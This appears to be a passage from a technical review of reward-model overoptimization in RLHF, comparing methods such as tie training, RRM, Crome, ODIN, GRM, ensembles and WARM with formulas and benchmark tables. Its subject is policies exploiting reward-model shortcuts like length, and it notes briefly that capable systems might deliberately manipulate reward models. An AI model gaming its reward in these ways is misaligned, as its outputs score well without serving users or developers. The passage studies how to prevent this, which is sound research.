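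The problem was hard to detect with ordinary tests. On the attempts used for training, the reward learned by a larger network was closer to the true reward than the one learned by a smaller network (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233, where zero means equivalent rewards), but on the states that the policies visited, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598). Similarly, when labels were noisy, test accuracy stayed high while the policy got worse.

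These networks had two small hidden layers and no pretraining, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often a language model would fail this way. A pretrained reward model starts with much more information about what a good answer looks like, but it still has to extrapolate when a policy writes something outside the range of the comparisons it was trained on.

### Why the training environments can miss what the policy finds

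Two reward models can give the same score to every response in the training data and differ only on answers of more than 3,000 words, which the data doesn't contain. However the developer divides the data into environments, both models have the same average loss, variance of losses, worst-group loss and IRMv1 penalty. The ERM, IRMv1, V-REx and group DRO objectives therefore have the same value for both models. Only the network's architecture, pretraining and regularization can favour the one that scores long answers correctly.

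Optimization will steer a policy toward responses unlike those in the preference data if the reward model scores them highly. Suppose one response in 100,000 contains a fault that the reward model badly overrates. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses, so the chance that the fault appears in it is about 18%. With best-of-60,000 sampling, the fault has a 45% chance of appearing among the candidates for a single prompt, and when it does, the response containing it is likely to score highest and be selected. Reinforcement learning would make the fault more common.

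### When earlier checkpoints help

Comparisons of the policy's own recent outputs address this directly, since they contain whatever the policy has started to exploit. Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)), and the total is

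R = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k).

The gain over a single round is β·d·log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. It also assumes ordinary training in each round, so the benefit comes from new data, not from an invariance penalty.

Checkpoints could also make good environments. Suppose the longer response wins 85% of comparisons in the first round. The next policy pads its answers, and the longer response wins only 70% in the second round. If the rounds are the same size, a length-only model has a lower average loss than a quality-only model (0.533 against 0.562), so ERM would choose the length-only model. V-REx rejects that model once the penalty weight exceeds about 3.4, compared with 18.6 for the original environments. A smaller weight also does less damage if one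 round has noisier labels.

This advantage holds only in a narrow range. If the longer response won fewer than 65% of the second round's comparisons, the quality-only model would have the lower average loss, and ERM would choose it too. The standard also has to stay fixed between rounds. As a policy improves, both responses in a pair may be good, which makes it harder for raters to choose between them. Quality then predicts labels less accurately in later rounds, and an invariance penalty can count that drop as instability.

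The robot experiments were less encouraging. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original attempts, and updated both the reward and the policy. The learned reward still had very low test error and still represented the wrong goal. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, but it shows that new comparisons don't guarantee a correction. In a separate test on the reaching task, they generated the original training data from checkpoints of a policy instead of adding random actions to an expert policy. The resulting policies were no better. The checkpoints predated the learned reward, so their data couldn't include attempts to exploit it.

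Checkpoints from earlier rounds therefore help most when the current policy is exaggerating a behavior that earlier policies had begun to show, and people have compared enough examples of that behavior. They help least with new exploits that appear only after the latest reward model is in use. Gao and colleagues add that their scaling laws may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which their 2022 models were not.

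A developer can seek out informative comparisons instead of waiting for a policy to produce them. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti choose pairs to label where the reward model is uncertain. They also use the transitivity of preferences, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* recommends targeted interventions in data collection because passively gathered comparisons reproduce the correlations already in the prompts and responses. To vary length, for example, a developer could ask people to compare a padded answer with a concise one that has the same content. These methods work only for cues that someone has thought to vary or that the model's uncertainty reveals.

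## Do simpler methods work as well?

Simpler methods keep the Bradley–Terry loss and change the training pairs, the output layer or the number of models. On RewardBench, the most successful of these methods added between 5 and 17 points to the average accuracy of a standard reward model. PRISM's correlation penalty added about three points, and DRO over a ball of distributions added at most 0.6. However, the best data methods also teach a reward model much the same invariance, through training examples.

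### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but may differ in length, tone or anything else that shouldn't matter. In tie training, the developer mixes such pairs into the ordinary comparisons and picks the "preferred" response at random. Suppose a reward model gives the longer response in a tied pair a margin of 1.73, like the length-only model in the earlier example. When the random label favours the longer response, the loss pulls the margin up with a strength of 0.15. When the label favours the shorter one, the loss pulls it down with a strength of 0.85. The margin therefore shrinks on average until it reaches zero. Averaged over both labels, the loss on a tie is

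−½ · [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ] ≈ 0.69 + m²/8 for small m.

Training on ties acts like a penalty on the squared difference between two scores that should be equal, which enforces counterfactual invariance one pair at a time. Causal reward modelling was also meant to enforce this invariance, but it compared whole groups of responses because suitable pairs were hard to get.

In the length example, ERM gives length a weight of 1.73 and quality a weight of 1.10. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties that differ in length, the weights become about 1.07 and 0.96, so the model still follows length whenever the two cues disagree. If a third are ties, the weights are about 0.91 and 0.95, so the model follows quality instead, and accuracy in deployment rises from 10% to 75%.

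Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that more ordinary comparisons can't do the same job. They analyse DPO for a policy that weights a fixed set of features. DPO then reduces to logistic regression on feature differences, so the mathematics also covers a reward model that trains only its output layer. Let q be the preferred response's lead over the rejected one in a quality feature, and s its lead in a spurious feature. If margins are small, the best weight on the spurious feature, given unlimited data, is proportional to

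E[q²]·E[s] − E[q·s]·E[q].

The first term is a bias in the averages: preferred responses have more of the spurious feature. The second comes from the correlation between the spurious feature and quality. Unless the two terms cancel, the model relies on the spurious feature, and more data from the same source won't change that. (Balancing length between preferred and rejected responses removes only the first term, a limitation that *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also notes. If length and quality remain positively correlated, the formula then gives length a negative weight.)

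The terms cancel if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, from a utility that depends only on quality, and the reward model can represent that quality. With unlimited data, the loss is then lowest at the true weights, where length has zero weight, even if length and quality are strongly correlated. The claim about unlimited data therefore holds only if the spurious feature helps predict the label beyond what the model's quality features can. This is likely in practice, because labellers may like long answers regardless of quality, or judge facts that the model can't check.

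The proof that ties shrink the spurious weight assumes small margins, fixed features, tied responses with identical quality features and a further regularity condition. In the simplest case, with a share t of ties, the weight falls to at most

(1 − t)·v / [ (1 − t)·v + t·u ]

of its former size, where v and u are the variances of the spurious difference in ordinary pairs and in ties. With 25% ties and u five times as large as v, that is 37.5%. Ties that barely differ in the spurious feature do little.

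Moya and colleagues also tested settings outside these assumptions. In a small neural network with a reversed shortcut, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy from about 25% to 70%. In another test, a language model chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size were correlated with them in training.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
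|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The tie-trained model did better with a reversed correlation than with none, which is odd and may mean that the test sets differ in difficulty. The gain of more than 22 points is still large. But the data are synthetic, and the researchers trained a policy and built the ties using their knowledge of which details were irrelevant.

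Real ties may be easy to get, because developers often throw them away. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that Meta's Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO. In the follow-up *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues show that some ties are more useful than others. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model's margin is already zero, so they select the ties with the largest margins and match the effect of random selection with fewer pairs. This could backfire if some pairs are mislabeled as ties, since a large margin may also mean that one response really is better.

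### Borrowing responses from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024; not the RM-Bench team) build extra pairs from existing responses. For each comparison, they pick two others at random and take their four responses, which are off-topic for the original prompt. They treat each of the two on-topic responses as better than each of the four off-topic ones, which gives eight new pairs. They count the six pairs of off-topic responses as ties.

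In the eight new pairs that have a winner, the originally rejected response wins as often as the preferred one. Any cue that went with the preferred response, such as bold text, therefore does not predict the winner in these pairs, even if nobody has identified the cue. The team scored a random half of the new pairs with a standard reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, and the new mixture was close to balanced.

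RRM addresses only cues that are visible without the prompt. Flattery that echoes the user's opinion appears only in on-topic responses, which are always preferred to off-topic ones, so RRM does not train the model to stop rewarding it.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points in Chat-Hard and 5 in safety, but fell by 4 in reasoning. Many of the wrong answers in Chat-Hard don't follow the instruction, and RRM's extra pairs train a model to reject fluent answers to the wrong question. This may explain the Chat-Hard gain more simply than the removal of a shortcut would.

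### Rewriting answers to change their quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method that uses a language model to write new responses. The language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to respond to these qualities by training to prefer the better version. To teach it to ignore other differences, Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and trains on them as ties, with the same loss as in tie training.

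They trained standard, RRM and Crome reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. These are the RewardBench results for the models that score one response at a time:

| Base model | Average: standard | RRM | Crome | Chat-Hard: standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 46.3 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
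| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |

RRM added at least ten points in Chat-Hard with every base model, so another team has now confirmed its original result. Crome had the best averages, but it beat RRM in Chat-Hard only with the smallest model. Much of its lead comes from safety, where it scored 6 to 11 points higher than RRM. That safety lead may come from knowledge in the new answers, which the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, as well as from the removal of shortcuts. For models that compare two responses directly, Crome's gain with Gemma-2-9B was 6.6 points when Gemini wrote the answers and 4.5 when the smaller Gemma-3-27B did.

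Crome was also more accurate on reWordBench, which Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct because it hadn't been released, but Crome started from a higher score on RewardBench. In the runs with Gemma-3-27B, the standard model lost 26% of its RewardBench accuracy after rewording, RRM lost 22% and Crome lost 20%. Most of the reduction in fragility therefore came with RRM's simple recombination, and Crome's loss was still more than three-quarters of the standard model's.

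GPT-4 compared the responses that Crome and the standard model selected in best-of-n sampling. Crome won 28% and lost 14% of comparisons at n = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at n = 32. At every n, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its lead grew because ties became rarer, presumably because two reward models seldom pick the same response out of 32. Srivastava and colleagues instead see the larger lead as evidence of robustness to rare shortcuts, which show up only in large samples.

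### A separate output for length

*ODIN* (2024) replaces the reward model's output layer with two linear heads, one for quality and one for length, whose scores are summed to predict the preference. Extra loss terms push the quality head's correlation with length towards zero, push the length head's correlation with length towards one, and keep the two heads' weights orthogonal. The developer discards the length head before training a policy. The method adds negligible computation.

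On 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset, ODIN reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when the shorter response was preferred, which is still below chance, and fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when the longer one was preferred. A gap of 37 points remained even though the correlation across different prompts was near zero, a weakness ODIN shares with PRISM. Part of the gap may be legitimate. If longer answers really are better more often, labelling mistakes make up a larger share of the cases where the shorter one was preferred, which would lower accuracy on those cases.

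Liu, Xiong and colleagues used ODIN as a baseline, training policies with DPO on each reward model's rankings and comparing them with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2:

| Reward model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

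ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved almost four-fifths of RRM's gain in the adjusted win rate. RRM did better on the unadjusted win rate, where ODIN's short answers counted against it. The six tied pairs per comparison made almost no difference to RRM, so its benefit comes mainly from the pairs in which an on-topic answer wins. Ties did help Crome, though: adding any of the kinds that Srivastava and colleagues tried worked better than training on the rewritten pairs alone.

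*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one cue can leave a policy free to exploit another. *HARVE* (2026) corrects several cues at once without retraining. It uses a small set of matched good and exploitative responses to find directions in a reward model's hidden states that are associated with selected kinds of exploitation. It then removes those directions from the output layer's weights. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness to exploitative responses more than fine-tuning did. Like last-layer retraining on images, the method assumes that the network has already learned the relevant features.

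### Keeping the language model's features intact

GRM, short for generalizable reward model, makes no use of environments, groups or named cues. A new output layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort the features that a language model learned during pretraining. To limit this, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-generation head alongside the reward head and minimize

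(1 − α) · Bradley–Terry loss + α · text-generation loss.

In the version that worked best, the text-generation loss rewards the model for assigning high probability to the preferred responses. The team (not the one behind CausalRM) compared GRM with standard reward models and with ensembles of three. These are the RewardBench averages for 40,000 and 400,000 training comparisons:

| Reward model | Gemma-2B, 40,000 | Gemma-2B, 400,000 | Mistral-7B, 40,000 | Mistral-7B, 400,000 |
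|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 65.2 | 71.0 | 69.3 | 76.6 |
| GRM, linear head | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.3 | 79.5 |

GRM helped most when training data was scarce. With either base model, it did better when trained on 40,000 comparisons than the standard model did when trained on 400,000. On Chat-Hard, however, it gained only about two points at the larger size, which suggests that GRM improves the model's general features more than it reduces reliance on shortcuts.

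The gains at 400,000 comparisons also depend on the baseline. Mandal and colleagues, who tested DRO over a ball, used the same number of comparisons from the same collection and the same two base model families. Their standard reward models scored 72.3% and 79.3%, about the same as GRM. Differences in ordinary training can evidently be as large as the regularizer's effect.

The overoptimization tests are stronger evidence. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, replaced human judges. It labelled 20,000 comparisons for training the other reward models. With best-of-405 sampling and Mistral-7B reward models, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with GRM but only 0.5 with the standard model. When PPO was used with the standard model, the gold score soon began to fall while the standard model's own score kept rising. With GRM, the gold score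 continued to rise, and it stayed fairly stable even when 25% of the labels were wrong.

### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested two cautious ways to combine the scores: taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. Both make it harder for a policy to exploit a mistake that only one model makes. Coste and colleagues report that these ensembles always reduced overoptimization with PPO. In the GRM experiments, taking the lowest of three scores also helped, but less than GRM did.

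Ensembles have a weakness, which is that models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same shortcuts. If every member favors the longer response by a margin of 1.73, the members don't disagree, and the lowest margin is still 1.73. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs, but that errors shared by all members can still be exploited. Ensembles therefore help more with unfamiliar inputs than with biased labels.

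Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM* by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaging their weights, so only one model has to run. They report that, on a summarization task, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. That is a large difference, but averaging, like ensembling, can't remove a shortcut that all the models have learned.

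### Training on discovered errors

A developer can also search for responses that the reward model misjudges and add them to the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that this makes reward models harder to exploit and improves the policies trained on them. REFORM (ACL 2026) also searches for a reward model's failures and retrains the model on them. Unlike a penalty computed on the original comparisons, this approach can address mistakes that those comparisons don't contain. It requires an independent way to tell that a high-scoring response is bad.

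Collecting new comparisons after each round of policy training is a slower version of the same idea. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that reward models became more robust with each round, especially when they were trained on the pooled data from all rounds. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

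### How much depends on the base model and the data?

A larger base model can help more than any of these methods. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, moving from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B raised a standard model's average by 13.6 points, while Crome added 6.9 to the smaller model and 6.3 to the larger one. In Chat-Hard, the larger base model added 20.6 points and RRM added about ten more. Since the methods still helped the larger model, a team can use both.

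The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of method, even when average scores are similar. Two teams trained a standard Gemma-2-9B model to compare pairs of responses, one using UltraFeedback and the other a mixture of eight datasets that included it. Their averages were 81.2% and 80.6%, but their Chat-Hard scores were 63.6% and 51.5%, a gap nearly as large as RRM's gain on Chat-Hard. The source of the responses also matters. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared data written by many language models with data from a single pair of models, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality fixed. Accuracy during training differed by about 27%, which the paper attributes to telltale patterns in the single pair's responses that the policy exploited without improving.

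Another option is a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text. Some now write out their reasoning or a list of criteria first, which takes more compute for every judgement. The simplest kind reads two responses and outputs "A" or "B". Srivastava and colleagues tested this kind with standard training. It scored 2 and 5 points higher than models that score each response separately when built on the two larger base models, but 12 points lower when built on the smallest. An early-2024 version of GPT-4, used as a general-purpose judge, scored 74.3% in Chat-Hard, compared with 67.8% for an 8-billion-parameter GRM, although GRM had the higher average. A model that understands the question well may need less protection from misleading style.

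A reward model can be highly accurate without being robust, as the paraphrase attacks on the top-ranked Skywork model showed. The main results for RRM, Crome and GRM also come from the original RewardBench, whose scores are only weakly related to results after RLHF. The hard comparisons in RM-Bench would test more directly whether these methods remove shortcuts.

### The methods compared

Tie training and Crome's ties enforce invariance by training the model on pairs that deserve equal scores. RRM's recombined wins enforce it by breaking the link between a cue and the label, much as data balancing does. ODIN and the MMD penalty from causal reward modelling build the invariance into the loss. GRM, ensembles and WARM don't aim at invariance to any particular cue. The gains below are each method's largest over standard training in the experiments described here. They come from different tests,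 so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Labels needed | Extra compute | Best measured gain | Kind of shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Pairs of equal quality | More training pairs | 22.5 points (DPO policy, synthetic data) | Reversed shortcut |
| RRM | None | About 3.4 times as many pairs | 14 points in Chat-Hard | New benchmarks, planted phrase, rewording |
| Crome | None from people; a language model writes and labels pairs | Generating and training on new pairs | 17 points on RewardBench, from a weak baseline | New benchmarks, rewording, best-of-32 |
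| ODIN | Response length | Almost none | 6 points where the shorter answer won | Misleading length, policy training |
| GRM | None | A text-generation loss | 10 points on RewardBench with 40,000 pairs | New benchmarks, best-of-405, PPO |
| Ensemble of three | None | Three times the training and scoring | 3 points on RewardBench | New benchmarks, best-of-405, PPO |
| WARM | None | Several training runs, one model in use | 79.4% win rate for the policy | Policy training |
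| Training on discovered errors | A check on each discovered error | Repeated search and retraining | Better policies after RLHF | Adversarial responses |
| MMD penalty | The named cue | Little | 8 points with a planted phrase, 1.4 in maths | Weakened shortcut, new datasets |
| DRO over a ball | None | Little | 0.6 points on RewardBench | New benchmarks |
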